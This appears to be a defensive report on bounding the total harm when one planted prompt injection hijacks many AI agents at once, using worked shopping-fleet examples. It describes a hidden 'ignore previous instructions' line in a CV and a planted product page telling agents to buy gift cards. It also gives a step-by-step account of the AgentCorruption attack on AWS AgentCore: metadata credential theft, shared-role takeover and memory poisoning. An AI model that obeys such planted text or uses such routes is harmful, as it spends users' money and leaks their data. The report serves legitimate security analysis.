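# Limiting the total harm when one planted prompt injection hijacks many AI agents at once

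## Background: why a limit on one hijacked agent may not limit the total

An AI agent is a language model (a program that produces text by predicting how a given text continues) connected to tools that turn its output into actions. Depending on its tools, an agent can send email, run code, search the web or buy things. People deploy agents so they don't have to approve every step, which means an agent can do something its owner never wanted before anyone checks.

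In a prompt injection, an outside attacker writes instructions into content that an agent will read while working, such as a web page or an email, and the agent follows them as if its owner had given them. Developers have no reliable way to prevent this, so many argue that an agent is safe by assuming that an attacker will eventually hijack it and showing that the hijacked agent can do only limited damage. This is a good argument for a single agent. But companies deploy thousands of agents with the same model and tools, and one planted text can reach a large share of them on the same day. Developers then can't tell from the limit on each agent how much damage the agents could do in total.

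### How a prompt injection works

David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), explains prompt injection with the example of a recruiter who has a language model screen job applications. The example is from *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which the NCSC published in December 2025.

1. The recruiter's software holds a fixed instruction, which asks the model to score whether a CV meets the requirements.
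2. A candidate adds a line of hidden text to the CV. It tells the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the CV for interview.
3. The software pastes the instruction and the CV together into one prompt, the text that the model is to continue.
4. The prompt now contains two instructions, one from the recruiter and one from the candidate. If the model follows the candidate's, the CV goes through.

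The candidate never had access to the recruiter's system. Sending in a CV was enough.

When the model has tools, the result can be much worse than a wasted interview. For example, a phishing email can lead an agent that monitors a mailbox to download malware, according to *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance from the Australian Cyber Security Centre and five other agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. David C's rule for the size of the damage is to assume the worst that could happen if the attacker had direct access to the agent's tools.

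The comparison with SQL injection in David C's title explains why he thinks prompt injection will remain a problem. SQL is a language for querying databases, and in an SQL injection an attacker types SQL into a field such as a search box and the database runs it as a command. Programmers can prevent this by sending the command and the user's input separately, so that the database never treats the input as a command. A language model has no such separation. It receives both the recruiter's instruction and the candidate's CV as tokens, the fragments of text it works with, and only predicts the next token. Researchers are trying to detect injections, to train models to give the developer's instructions priority, and to mark which parts of a prompt are data. In David C's view, all of these methods try to add a distinction between instructions and data to a technology that doesn't have one. Filters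 for known phrases work even less well, because an attacker can keep rewording the same instruction. He concludes that developers may never fully eliminate prompt injection, and he warns against buying any product whose maker claims to stop it.

This argument is based on how the models work, and it undermines any claim of safety that depends on attacks never succeeding. It gives no figure for the current success rate, and it is compatible with that rate falling a long way.

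### Granting the hijack

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. Operators of nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms wrote safety cases for regulators long before AI agents were in use. A safety case has a main claim, narrower claims that together support it, and evidence for those claims, such as test results and design documents.

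The evidence that an agent rarely follows planted instructions is poor, though the obvious safety case for the agent would rest on that claim. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners point out that the results of agent security tests can change with small changes of wording and vary between scenarios, and that the tests capture only part of real conditions. An attacker will choose wording that the tests did not include.

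An assume-compromise argument avoids the difficulty. It is a safety argument that grants the attacker control of the agent and shows that the resulting harm is limited. Take an invented company that runs 20,000 shopping agents, one for each customer. An agent compares products, reads reviews and places orders, and it can spend at most $200 before a person must approve. The company's argument would go like this:

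1. Grant that an attacker controls the agent completely and can have it attempt anything.
2. List what the agent can touch: the customer's payment method, delivery address and order history, and any accounts it has logged in to.
3. Work out the worst the attacker could do with each item, counting only limits that hold whatever the model's output is. Here the payment service, which is ordinary software outside the model, refuses to go past $200 until the customer approves.
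4. Show that the worst result is tolerable. The company can refund $200.

The $200 is the per-agent harm bound, written b: the most harm one hijacked agent can do in a stated period. (Money stands in here for harm of every kind. If a leaked delivery address matters, it has to go into b as well.)

Enforcing a spending limit in the payment service is appealing because engineers can check whether the service enforces it far more conclusively than they can check how a language model will respond to a text nobody has written yet. David C also recommends safeguards that work without a language model and constrain what the system can do. He cites a rule from an exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. Strictly applied, the rule would forbid a shopping agent to spend any of the customer's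 money once it had read a seller's page, which would make the agent nearly useless. A company that still wants the agent to buy things can compromise by capping its spending.

### The principle behind it, and the official advice

This reasoning predates AI agents. Organisations used to defend a computer network at its edge and trust whatever was inside. Intruders still got in, so security engineers began designing networks as though an intruder were already inside, a principle called "assume breach". They made systems check every request, gave each account only the access it needed ("least privilege"), and divided the network so that capturing one machine did not give access to the rest. The NCSC still recommends both principles to organisations that face automated attack tools, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools*.

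That advice concerns outside attackers, but practitioners have since applied the principle to the agents an organisation runs itself. ISACA's *Managing Malevolent AI Agents*, a blog post from an association of IT auditors and security managers, recommends an architecture that assumes compromise from the start and keeps the "blast radius" small. Engineers use this term for everything that one failed or captured component can damage.

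Containment is also central to the six government agencies' guidance, which CISA (2026), the US cyber security agency, announced on 1 May. The agencies recommend that organisations use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, give them the fewest privileges the task allows, isolate them, and require a person's approval before high-impact actions. Until standards mature, they advise organisations to expect unexpected behaviour and to prioritise containment and reversibility over efficiency. An assume-compromise argument would fail for the agent in one of their scenarios. An organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker who compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow gains all of that access, and can then alter contracts and approve payments while the logs look normal. The NCSC concludes in its own summary, quoted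 in Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*, that an agent is not ready for deployment if the organisation cannot contain its actions.

The NCSC followed this with interim advice, prompted by several incidents in which AI systems had taken unsanctioned actions. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* dates the advice to 20 August. Turner's fuller account, *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*, reports that the NCSC counts the credentials available to an agent as part of its blast radius. These include API keys (secret strings that let one program use another), OAuth grants (permissions to act on a user's account with some other service), SSH keys for logging in to remote machines, and sessions that are still logged in. Suppose the shopping agent has an open session with a shop that stores the customer's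 card. An order placed there might never pass through the company's payment service, and the true b would then be whatever the shop allows.

### What the limit leaves open

Suppose the company has done all this properly and one agent can lose at most $200. An attacker posts a product page on a large marketplace, with a hidden instruction for any shopping agent to order a $200 gift card from the attacker's store. If all 20,000 agents read the page and follow the instruction, the total loss is $4 million.

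Every agent has stayed within its limit, so the payment service had no reason to refuse an order, and the argument still holds for each agent individually. The mistake is to assume that because the company can bear one such loss, it can bear 20,000 of them. A company that refunds one customer $200 every day pays out $73,000 in a year, and may well treat that as a cost of doing business. If it makes 20,000 of those refunds in an afternoon, it pays out $4 million, which it may not survive.

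This is called correlated compromise, in which one cause hijacks many agents, so they fail together. The cause here is the page they all read. A common cause is anything several agents share whose failure or capture affects them all. A model, a tool or a credential can also be one.

The six agencies deal with part of this. They describe how one compromised agent can set off a cascade by passing false information and malicious plans to others, and how an agent that fully trusts a compromised one is compromised too. They warn against sharing secret keys across several agents, and they note that a web search can bring planted instructions into an agent's prompt. But they don't consider what happens when the same search brings the same instructions to thousands of separate agents, and they set no limit on the combined loss.

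Several recommendations from the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners would not stop the shopping fleet, because these assess one action at a time. A $200 purchase is a low-risk task by most standards, and it is too small to need a person's approval under a rule that reserves approval for actions where an error would have serious consequences. The Centre and its partners also suggest having redundant agents check each other's outputs, and having several agents approve actions of moderate importance. This helps against an error peculiar to one agent, but much less if the checking agents run the same model and have read the same page.

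The agencies come closest to addressing total harm in their last pages, where they say that analyzing single components is insufficient and recommend methods that treat the system as a whole. An analyst using these methods could put "the fleet loses $4 million in a day" at the top of the list of losses to prevent. But the agencies recommend looking at the whole system because risks often emerge from interactions between its parts, and the 20,000 shopping agents need not interact at all.

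Most of the measures Turner describes in the NCSC's August advice apply to the individual agent, which gets its own identity, permissions and sandbox (a closed environment that controls what the agent can connect to). One measure could limit the total: the NCSC wants organisations to be able to halt all agent activity immediately. A company that did so would cap its loss at whatever the agents had spent by then, but it would have to notice the attack first. David C does foresee a "wave of breaches", but he has in mind what happened with SQL injection, where attackers spent a decade or so exploiting the same kind of flaw in many separately built websites, rather than one text that works everywhere on one day.

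This attack also differs from an injection that copies itself, in which a hijacked agent writes the malicious text into its own messages and the agents that read them pass it on, like a computer worm. How far such an injection spreads depends on which agents communicate with each other. Engineers can slow it by cutting links between agents, dividing them into separate groups and authenticating the messages they exchange, and the six agencies recommend all of these. These measures do nothing against the product page, because the attacker only needs a source that many agents read. Each shopping agent could run on its own machine, with no connection to any other, and all 20,000 would still read the page, because reading product pages is their job.

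For this case, with one planted source and many separate readers, the total harm is a product of four quantities:

total = N × R × s × b

- N is the number of agents in the fleet, meaning all the deployed agents that the safety argument covers. In the example it is 20,000.
- R, the reach, is the share of the fleet that reads the planted text before someone removes or blocks it.
- s, the success share, is the share of the agents reading the text that carry out its instruction.
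- b is the per-agent harm bound, here $200.

N × R is the number of agents that read the text, and N × R × s is the number that the attacker hijacks. Multiplying by b assumes that each hijacked agent does the full $200 of damage and that the harms add up, which is plausible for refunds but less obvious for other kinds of harm. The total reaches its maximum of $4 million when R and s are both 1.

An assume-compromise argument for one agent establishes b. It provides no evidence about s, because it assumes the hijack, and it doesn't address R, because it considers only one agent. A company that wants to claim a total below $4 million for the same fleet therefore has to lower b, find evidence that R or s is smaller than 1, or put a control on all the agents together. Testing the payment service's $200 limit more thoroughly will not help with any of these.

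## State what the limit covers and whether harms add up

"An agent can lose at most $200" is too vague to multiply by 20,000 agents. It leaves open what period the $200 covers, whether a restarted agent gets another $200, and whose losses count. Two engineers could both confirm that the payment service enforces the limit, yet assume daily losses that differ by a factor of six. Multiplying even a precise limit can give the wrong total, because some kinds of harm grow much faster than the number of agents and others hardly grow at all.

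### The unit, the period and the victims

Suppose the payment service keeps a running total for each session and lets the agent spend up to $200 per session without anyone's approval. A session is one run of the agent, from a fresh start until it closes, during which the model keeps what it has read in its prompt. The agent opens a session for each shopping task, and a busy customer gives it six tasks a day. If the agent comes across the planted page in all six, it can spend $1,200 that day without any session exceeding the limit, and a fleet of 20,000 such agents can spend $24 million. If the planted text can also get the agent to open new sessions, for example by claiming that the checkout only works in a fresh window, the per-session limit no longer caps the daily total.

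Counting by the calendar day is better, but a hijacked agent can still spend $200 just before midnight and $200 just after. Limiting spending over any 24-hour period prevents this.

| When the running total resets | Most one agent can spend in 24 hours | All 20,000 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Never within any 24 hours | $200 | $4 million |
| At midnight | $400 | $8 million |
| At each new session, six a day | $1,200 | $24 million |
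| At each new session, which the agent can open at will | No limit | No limit |

The period the limit covers also has to match how long the attack lasts. If the planted page stays up for three days, a limit of $200 a day allows $600 per agent. An agent that saved the instruction in its notes might keep spending after the page is gone.

The company must also decide whether the limit b applies to each session, agent, user account or customer organisation, and count N in the same unit. If an agent can start helper agents, each with its own $200, then b is more than $200, so it's safer to set the limit per user account. A limit on the whole organisation matters when one party bears many of the losses. For example, an employer that gives agents to 500 staff and pays for them all from one company card can lose $100,000 while every account stays within its limit.

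The $200 covers only the customer's money, because that is all the payment service counts. It doesn't include a leaked address, the loss to a shop that ships goods and then has the payment reversed, or the trouble caused to a stranger who receives 20,000 messages. Each of these needs its own bound, or a plain statement that the argument doesn't cover it.

The company could multiply the limit if it let all the agents and sessions acting for one account together spend at most $200 of that customer's money in any 24 hours, not counting orders whose exact contents the customer has approved. N would then be the number of accounts, and N × b would be the most that customers could lose in a day through spending they hadn't approved.

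### What a formal proof covers

The exception for approved orders has to be that narrow. In *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, Dongol (2026) models agents and injections mathematically and checks the proofs by computer, using Isabelle/HOL. In one case, the user approves the agent's next message, whatever it contains. An injected message can then arrive before the one the user wanted and use up the approval. With the shopping agent, a customer could approve a $900 laptop and the agent could buy $900 of gift cards instead. The $200 limit wouldn't prevent this, because a person has approved a purchase. If the user has to approve the exact contents, an injected message gets through only when it is identical to the approved one.

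Dongol's main subject is secrets. Consider a calendar assistant that sends its owner's free times to anyone who asks for a meeting. It discloses private data by design, so a rule that private data must never influence what an outsider sees would reject it. Dongol's test is whether an injection adds anything to what the agent discloses anyway. The agents in the model have a plan, a list of steps that a trusted planner fixes from the user's request before the agent reads anything from outside. They also have a monitor, trusted software outside the model that allows or denies each tool call. Dongol compares the real agent with a reference agent, which has the same plan and monitor but a model that never obeys untrusted content:

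1. Take two runs of the real agent in which the attacker sends the same content but the user's secrets differ. If the attacker observes different things in the two runs, the agent leaks the difference between those secrets.
2. Look for two runs of the reference agent with the same two secrets in which the attacker also observes a difference. The attacker must again send the same content in both, though it may be other content than in step 1.
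3. If such a pair exists for every leak of the real agent, the agent is "relatively secure".

An injection with the instruction "send your calendar" passes, because the attacker could have gotten the calendar by asking for a meeting, but one with the instruction "also include the reset code" fails, because no email would make the reference agent send the code.

By the central theorem, an agent is relatively secure, whatever its plan, if the monitor revokes every tool an injection can call when the agent first reads untrusted content and never restores them. The monitor then denies every injected call, because such a call can only come after the agent has read the injection. The attacker sees nothing of a denied call, so learns nothing beyond what the reference agent would have disclosed. Revoking the tools even slightly later can fail. In one of Dongol's examples, the agent gives up its sending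 tool just after reading an email, and an injection can still get a message out in between.

The theorem holds even if the model behaves as badly as possible within certain limits. Each injection can produce only one tool call, and when the model obeys an injection cannot depend on the secrets or on the monitor's answers. The attacker sees the contents and order of messages but not their timing. For an agent that runs indefinitely, Dongol must also assume that the model eventually stops obeying injections.

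The limit also depends on assumptions about the deployment. The model must reach tools and outside content only through the monitor, a denied request must have no effect the attacker can see, and a new session must clear everything the model retained from untrusted content. Memory that carries over between sessions or a browser outside the monitor's control breaks these assumptions. Agents whose model chooses every call as it goes are out of scope, because they have no fixed plan to give to a reference agent. Many shopping agents would fail at least one of these conditions.

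Even an agent that cleared them would lose its ability to pay as soon as it read a product page. This doesn't count as a loss under relative security, because the reference agent loses the same tool. Dongol points out that a monitor that denies every call trivially passes the test.

The shopping company's limit is closer to a budget. In Dongol's example, the monitor allows one outgoing message per run. The attacker's email gets the agent to send the reset code, which uses up the budget, so the monitor then blocks the reply the user wanted. The agent fails the secrecy test even though the one-message limit holds, because a budget controls only how many calls go out, not which ones. That's enough for a spending limit, since b covers only how much money can leave. The attacker can still spend a customer's $200 on a gift card, leaving nothing for the groceries the customer wanted.

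The model also shows why it is easy to make the mistake of resetting a spending limit with each session. Once a new session has cleared the old injection from the agent's context, the monitor can safely restore the revoked tools, because it will revoke them again at the next untrusted read. Restoring the $200 already spent to the limit is unsafe even then, because the agent may read the same page again.

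Even if the company proved relative security for each of its 20,000 agents, it could not add up the results, because each is a yes or no rather than an amount. Dongol excludes quantitative guarantees and systems of several agents from the paper's scope. Dongol also excludes injections that make an agent act without leaking anything, such as the one that makes it order a $200 gift card.

Even for secrets, the basic definition doesn't measure how much information leaks. Suppose a reference agent only tells the attacker whether a guess at a password is right, and an injection makes the real agent send the whole password. The real agent still passes, because for any two passwords, some guess would distinguish them. (The theorem on revoking tools satisfies a stricter definition that rules this out.) Security verdicts also don't combine in any simple way. In one of the examples, an agent is secure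 with only an inbox tool or only a tool for fetching web pages, but it leaks when it has both.

A proof like this carries over to the whole fleet when the plan sends nothing to outsiders and all the assumptions hold. The proof covers the model's worst behaviour, so it still holds if one text hijacks every agent at once. The attacker then learns nothing from any of the 20,000 agents, and so nothing in total. But if the plan discloses something by design, the attacker can collect it from every agent, and the proof doesn't measure the harm from those combined disclosures.

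### Harms that grow faster than the number of agents

H(n) is the total harm when an attacker hijacks n agents. The formula N × R × s × b sets H(n) equal to n × b. This is safe for the customers' money as long as b is a hard limit. If no customer can lose more than $200 whatever the other agents are doing, n customers can't lose more than n × $200. The calculation isn't safe when the company measured b on one misbehaving agent while everything else was normal, or when the harm falls on people whose losses b leaves out.

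Suppose the company lets its agents buy shares, and a planted page tells them to buy a stock that the attacker already owns. One $200 order barely moves the price, but thousands of agents may each place one. Financial researchers have a good deal of data on the combined effect of many small orders, because large investors usually split a big order this way. The price change grows roughly as the square root of the total volume. *Anomalous price impact and the critical nature of liquidity in financial markets* (2011) cites studies of samples as large as 700,000 US stock orders, and *Strict universality of the square-root law in price impact across stocks* (2024) reviews earlier estimates of the exponent and finds them clustered around one half. *The "double" square-root law* (2025) finds that the rule already applies to the small orders that make up a large one, once the market has had time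 to absorb them.

Under the square-root rule, the price moves in proportion to the square root of the volume bought. The buyers pay the higher price on everything they buy, so the total extra cost grows as volume to the power 1.5. Suppose a test on one agent shows that its order costs one cent more than it would have at the undisturbed price. Multiplying by 20,000 agents gives an estimate of $200. But 20,000 such orders together move the price about 141 times as far as one does, so the total extra cost is about $28,000.

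That figure illustrates the growth and is not a forecast. *The Inelastic Market Hypothesis* (2021) notes that the rule holds for orders that are a small part of the market's volume and that traders execute neither too fast nor too slowly. An afternoon with 20,000 orders for an obscure stock could easily fall outside that range. The $200 limit still protects each buyer, but not the other investors who trade at the distorted price.

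*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) tests language models in a simulated market where they all receive the same false information. The market runs for 100 rounds and has one asset, whose true value starts at 100, rises to 120 in round 33 and falls to 90 in round 66. Language-model traders see the price, its recent history, their own cash and holdings, and a noisy signal of the true value, then decide what to buy or sell. The other traders place random orders. Ross and colleagues varied the share of language-model traders from none to all, and tested Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and versions of Gemini 2.0 Flash separately.

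When the models had accurate information, the price stayed closer to the true value as they replaced random traders. In a market made up entirely of language models, the average gap was between 1.3 and 2.1 points, depending on the model. The experimenters then gave every trader eight comments in every round, all claiming that the signal overstated the asset's value by 25–30% and telling traders to use the lower figure. This is much like a planted text with a reach of 1. With these comments, the gap grew with the share of language-model traders, and when they made up the whole market it was five to seven times as large as in a market of random traders. Under neutral comments, every order the models placed pushed the price towards the true value. Under the false comments, 68% of Gemini's orders did so, 54% of Haiku's and 42% of Sonnet's. The experimenters ran each of these conditions only three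 times, but the effect is large.

Why don't the errors average out? Ross and colleagues split each trader's action into a response to the gap between price and true value, and a remainder. If the remainders have variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ between traders, the variance of their average over N traders is

(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

Adding traders shrinks (1 − ρ)σ²/N towards zero but does not change ρσ². Ross and colleagues gave seven models the same 64 trading scenarios and estimated ρσ² at 0.010. A single model's variance was 0.021, so about half of it would remain however many models took part. The remainders were more alike between models with higher scores on general tests, and having the same developer made no significant difference. That last comparison uses 21 pairs drawn from seven models. Each model appears in six pairs, so the evidence is weaker than 21 independent observations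 would be.

The experiment can't settle whether harm grows faster than the number of agents. In the simulation, the price changes each round by a constant times net orders divided by N, the number of traders, so 20,000 traders who each sell one share move the price exactly as far as 20 would. Ross and colleagues varied the proportion of traders that were language models, and they say population size still needs to be tested. They also warn that a market with one asset and simplified liquidity leaves out much that could strengthen or weaken the effect they observed, and that nobody knows whether it occurs in other domains.

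Some harms are zero for one agent and severe for thousands. Suppose the planted page makes every agent request a quote from the same small shop. One request costs the shop nothing, so b is $0 and the formula gives a total of $0. But if the shop's website can handle 2,000 requests an hour and 20,000 arrive, the site goes down and the shop loses a day's sales. H(n) is zero up to the shop's capacity and jumps to the cost of an outage above it. A similar overload can happen without an attacker. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes a team of agents that share a daily allowance of calls to an online service. Each agent uses the service freely whenever that helps with its own task, so the allowance runs out early and every agent's work stops, including that of the agents that used little.

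Pieces of leaked information can reveal more when combined than they do separately. Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal (2025), in *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts*, built test scenarios in which several agents each hold one table that is harmless on its own, such as customer numbers with names or customer numbers with purchases. The attacker questions the agents one at a time and joins the answers. In one example, the joined tables reveal that a named man with no diagnosed heart condition is monitoring himself for one. Across a balanced set of 119 scenarios, when the agents only reasoned step by step before answering, the attacker got the private fact in more than 60% of the sensitive cases. When the agents pooled their records of the attacker's questions and any one of them could veto an answer, they blocked 86–90% of the sensitive questions. The researchers gave the attacker a correct plan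 of what to ask, so its success rates are closer to an upper limit than to what an attacker would achieve unaided.

In the shopping fleet, one agent might leak an order history that includes an address but no name, and another might leak a list of gifts its owner has sent, with the recipients' names and addresses. Somebody who matches the two on the address learns what a named person buys. A company that estimated the harm from each leak separately would have rated both as trivial.

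The company's own staff can be the bottleneck too. Suppose the refund team can handle 400 cases a day, and a customer whose money is missing pays $2 a day in overdraft fees. A single case adds almost nothing in fees. With 20,000 cases, the team needs 50 days, and the average customer waits 25 days and pays $50. The fees then total $1 million, on top of the $4 million in refunds. The formula for total fees is f × n² / (2c), where f is the daily fee, n the number of cases and c the number the team can handle in a day. Doubling the number of hijacked agents therefore quadruples the fees. Reid and colleagues warn of a similar overload earlier in the process, when agents act faster than the people overseeing them can review their actions.

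### Harms that grow more slowly

The sum can also be far too high. If all 20,000 agents hold the same API key, an attacker who steals it from one agent gains nothing by stealing it from the others. If misuse of the key could cost at most $1 million, a company that set b = $1 million and multiplied by the number of agents would report a possible loss of $20 billion. Similarly, under Dongol's definition, an injection that makes an agent send out a calendar it has already sent does not count as a new leak.

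For a shared secret, the company should count the loss once, without multiplying it by N. The smaller total isn't especially reassuring, because the whole loss occurs as soon as one agent obeys the injection. Cutting R × s from 50% to 1% reduces expected refunds by a factor of fifty, but it still leaves 200 hijacked agents, and the attacker needs only one of them to get the key.

### Other organisations' agents

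So far n has counted only the shopping company's own agents, but requests from other companies' agents also add to the load on the shop's website. If those agents have read the same page and already take up 1,900 of the 2,000 requests the website can handle in an hour, just over 100 of the shopping company's agents are enough to take the website down.

Reid and colleagues give this kind of problem a place in their framework, which they wrote at the Gradient Institute for Australia's industry department. They sort deployments by who governs the agents: one organisation, several organisations under agreed rules, or no common authority. Where several organisations are involved, they list "correlated decision-making at scale" as a risk. Many agents make the same decision at the same time because they react to the same signal, without any communication between them, and the risk is greater if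 they run on the same models. The example is a market such as insurance or retail energy:

1. One seller cuts its price slightly.
2. A large number of consumers' agents notice, and all switch to that seller at once.
3. The seller responds to the surge by raising its price.
4. The agents all move to whichever seller is now cheapest, and that seller raises its price in turn.

Every agent has found its customer a good deal at each step, but together they make the market swing from one seller to the next. No company could predict this from its own records, because each can observe its own agents but not the pattern they form with other companies' agents. Reid and colleagues call this a "population-scale monitoring gap".

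The mechanism is plausible, but there is little evidence that language-model agents already do this across organisations. The switching market is a thought experiment, and the historical case that Reid and colleagues cite, the 2010 US stock market crash that briefly wiped out about $1 trillion, involved trading algorithms without language models. The shopping company can still bound what its own customers lose, because the payment service enforces that limit whatever anyone else's agents do. To bound harm to the shop or to other investors, the company has to assume how many outside agents read the same page, and it should state that number in its argument so that a reviewer can dispute it.

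## List what the agents share: models, tools, credentials and platforms

The 20,000 shopping agents share more than the product page. They also run on another company's model, use tools that other companies maintain, and hold permissions that an engineer may have accepted as a default and forgotten. The company can estimate reach and success only for the common causes it knows about, so it has to list them first.

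### Making the inventory

An engineer starts with one row for each agent, or for each group of agents with an identical setup, and records:

- the model, with its exact version and the company that serves it
- the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) and the agent software, the ordinary program that passes text to the model and carries out its tool calls
- the tool servers and plug-ins, often from other companies, that let the agent do things such as search for prices
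- the credentials, and the execution role, which is the set of permissions a cloud platform gives to a running program
- the content sources: websites, mailboxes, news feeds and logs that the agent reads
- the filters that screen this content for injections
- the update channel, through which new versions of any of these reach the agent

The engineer then turns the table round. For each distinct entry, how many agents would an attacker gain by controlling it?

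What counts as controlling an entry depends on its kind. An attacker can exploit a shared model by finding one wording that it follows, without breaking into the model provider, and can exploit the marketplace with just a seller's account.

Suppose the shopping company runs 15,000 of its agents on model A and 5,000 on model B. It spreads all 20,000 evenly over four cloud accounts, with 5,000 in each, and 3,000 customers have added a plug-in that finds coupons.

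| Entry | What the attacker needs | Agents gained, at most |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | A wording that it obeys | 15,000 |
| Model B | A wording that it obeys | 5,000 |
| System prompt and agent software | A flaw in the current release | 20,000 |
| Price-search tool server | Write access to the server | 20,000 |
| Coupon plug-in | Write access to its code | 3,000 |
| Execution role, one per cloud account | One hijacked agent in that account | 5,000 |
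| Marketplace pages | A seller's account | 20,000 |
| Injection filter | A wording that it misses | 20,000 |
| Update channel | One engineer's login | 20,000 |

These counts are upper limits because they leave out reach and success share. The two models may be one common cause if the same wording works on both. The middle column matters as much as the counts. The marketplace and the update channel both lead to 20,000 agents, but anyone can open a seller's account on the marketplace.

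The payment service needs a row too, because it enforces the $200 limit for all 20,000 agents, and an attacker who controlled it could remove that limit. The company would then have to recalculate b as well as the number of hijacked agents.

It's best to fill in the rows from the running system, because design documents can be wrong. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers*, reviewed 15 academic designs for share-trading agents and examined the code of the seven that had released it. In four of the seven, the code lacked a component that the paper or documentation describes, such as QuantAgent's risk agent. They also rated the seven for safety, once from the papers and once from the code, and only 39 of 63 ratings agreed. A company may keep better records than a research group, but an inventory copied from a design document could still list a filter that nobody built.

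For credentials, the engineer should record everything the permissions allow, even if the agent uses only a small part of them.

### One hijacked agent and a shared role

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, offers a service called Bedrock AgentCore on which companies run their agents. On 8 October 2026, researchers at the security group Zenity Labs published an attack on it that they call AgentCorruption and presented it at a conference in Toronto. They had started with one agent that anyone could talk to, and ended with control of every other AgentCore agent in the same customer account and region (AWS divides its data centres into regions). Spcnet.it's *AgentCorruption* (2026) describes the steps:

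1. The researchers sent a malicious prompt to a public agent, such as a customer-support chatbot, that had an ordinary tool for making web requests.
2. The prompt told the agent to request an internal address, the metadata service, from which machines in Amazon's cloud collect their own temporary credentials. Nothing in the agent's virtual machine blocked the request, so the researchers got the credentials.
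3. These belonged to the default execution role, which covered AgentCore resources across the whole region instead of a single agent. The researchers could now list and run the account's other agents, read their active sessions, and take stored API keys and OAuth tokens for other business systems.
4. They downloaded the other agents' container images, the packages that hold a program and everything it needs to run, and so obtained the source code.
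5. They wrote instructions into an agent's long-term memory that made it forward future conversations to a destination they controlled. This would have continued even after they lost their original access.

The researchers needed only one agent to obey a malicious prompt to get the credentials. Those credentials then let them read the other agents' sessions and secrets without those agents reading or obeying anything. A test of how often each agent resists injection would have missed most of the danger.

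The attack didn't cross from one AWS customer to another, and Spcnet.it reports no known use by criminals. The researchers typed their prompt straight into the agent instead of planting it in a page. A page with a planted prompt could plausibly do the same to a shopping agent that follows links on the page, if the agent can reach the metadata service.

Zenity had reported the problem to AWS on 25 December 2025. AWS fixed it in two stages, according to SC Media's *Amazon Bedrock agent vulnerability allowed credential theft and code access*. By February 2026 it had moved AgentCore to a newer version of the metadata service, which gives credentials only to a program that has first obtained a session token through a separate request. A simple web tool is much less likely to be able to do that. But the excessive permissions remained until at least September 2026, when AWS stopped the default role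 from running other agents, reading their private conversations and reading stored secrets indiscriminately, as Spcnet.it reports. For about seven months, AWS had closed the easiest way to get the credentials, but an attacker who found another way could still use them against every agent in the account and region.

Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported such permissions before Zenity did. It had written to AWS five weeks earlier about a starter toolkit that automatically creates AgentCore agents and their roles. SecureW2's *AWS Bedrock ‘Agent God Mode’* dates the team's published findings to 8 April 2026. The toolkit's roles let any agent run any other agent in the account. They also let it use any of the account's code interpreters, which run code with their own permissions, so an attacker could use an interpreter to do things that the hijacked agent's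 role did not permit.

The roles also let an agent read and alter every other agent's memory, but only if it knew the memory's identifier, which is hard to guess. The same roles let it download every other agent's container image, and Unit 42 found the identifier inside an image. An engineer who reviewed the two permissions separately might reasonably have approved both. Dongol's example of the inbox tool and the web tool is similar, because each is secure on its own but they can leak data when used together.

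AWS told Unit 42 that the automatically created roles "should never be used in a production system", and added a warning to its documentation. Each customer then had to write a narrower role. It's fair to give customers that responsibility, but a company that used the automatic roles and missed the warning still had agents that could take over one another.

To count what a hijacked agent puts at risk, the engineer therefore has to follow the permissions. The engineer starts with one agent, marks everything its credentials can read or change, and adds every agent the attacker could control through any of those things. The engineer then repeats both steps for each added agent until nothing new appears. In the shopping fleet, an attacker who hijacks one agent could use the shared role to control all 5,000 in its cloud account. If that role can also write to the store from which all four accounts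 fetch their software, the attacker could control all 20,000.

Suppose one agent reads the planted page and obeys it. Then N × R × s is 1, and the formula gives a loss of $200. But if that agent's role lets the attacker control the other 4,999 agents in the account, the attacker can spend $1 million, even though the payment service still limits each agent to $200. The formula's estimate is too low by a factor of 5,000.

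The company can correct this by narrowing the role, or by treating each cloud account as the unit, so that N is 4 and b is $1 million. The maximum is $4 million either way, but the attacker needs far fewer successes to reach it. Say each agent has a 0.1% chance of falling to the page, independently of the others. With separate roles, the company expects 20 hijacked agents and a loss of $4,000. With shared roles, the chance that at least one of an account's 5,000 agents falls is

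1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99.3%

and the expected loss is about $3.97 million. Agents that run the same model won't fall independently, so their failures will bunch together and the chance of at least one will be lower than this. Even so, as with the shared API key, one success is enough.

### Why separate accounts can hide a shared cause

When credentials are stolen, four separate cloud accounts act roughly like four independent fleets, provided none of the credentials works in another account. AgentCorruption also stopped at the account boundary. But separate accounts don't protect against causes that reach all of them from outside, because all four receive the same software release on the same night, call the same price-search server and read the same marketplace. In the shopping company's table, splitting the fleet over four accounts reduces only the execution-role row.

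The four accounts' roles may not be independent. If engineers created them from the same default template, any mistake in the template will be in all four. An attacker would have to get into each account separately, unlike with a shared credential, but could use the same method each time. Even companies that have never dealt with each other can share a weakness this way if they all accepted the same supplier's default.

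Suppliers can also hide a shared dependency. The company might buy price data from two firms so that its agents can compare them, without knowing that both firms resell the same feed. The only remedy is to ask each supplier what its own service depends on and add the answer to the list.

Engineers can find some of these links by switching off one component at a time in a test copy of the fleet. If an agent fails when they switch off a component that isn't in its row, it has an unrecorded dependency. This test won't reveal every content source, because an agent that loses one website may read another.

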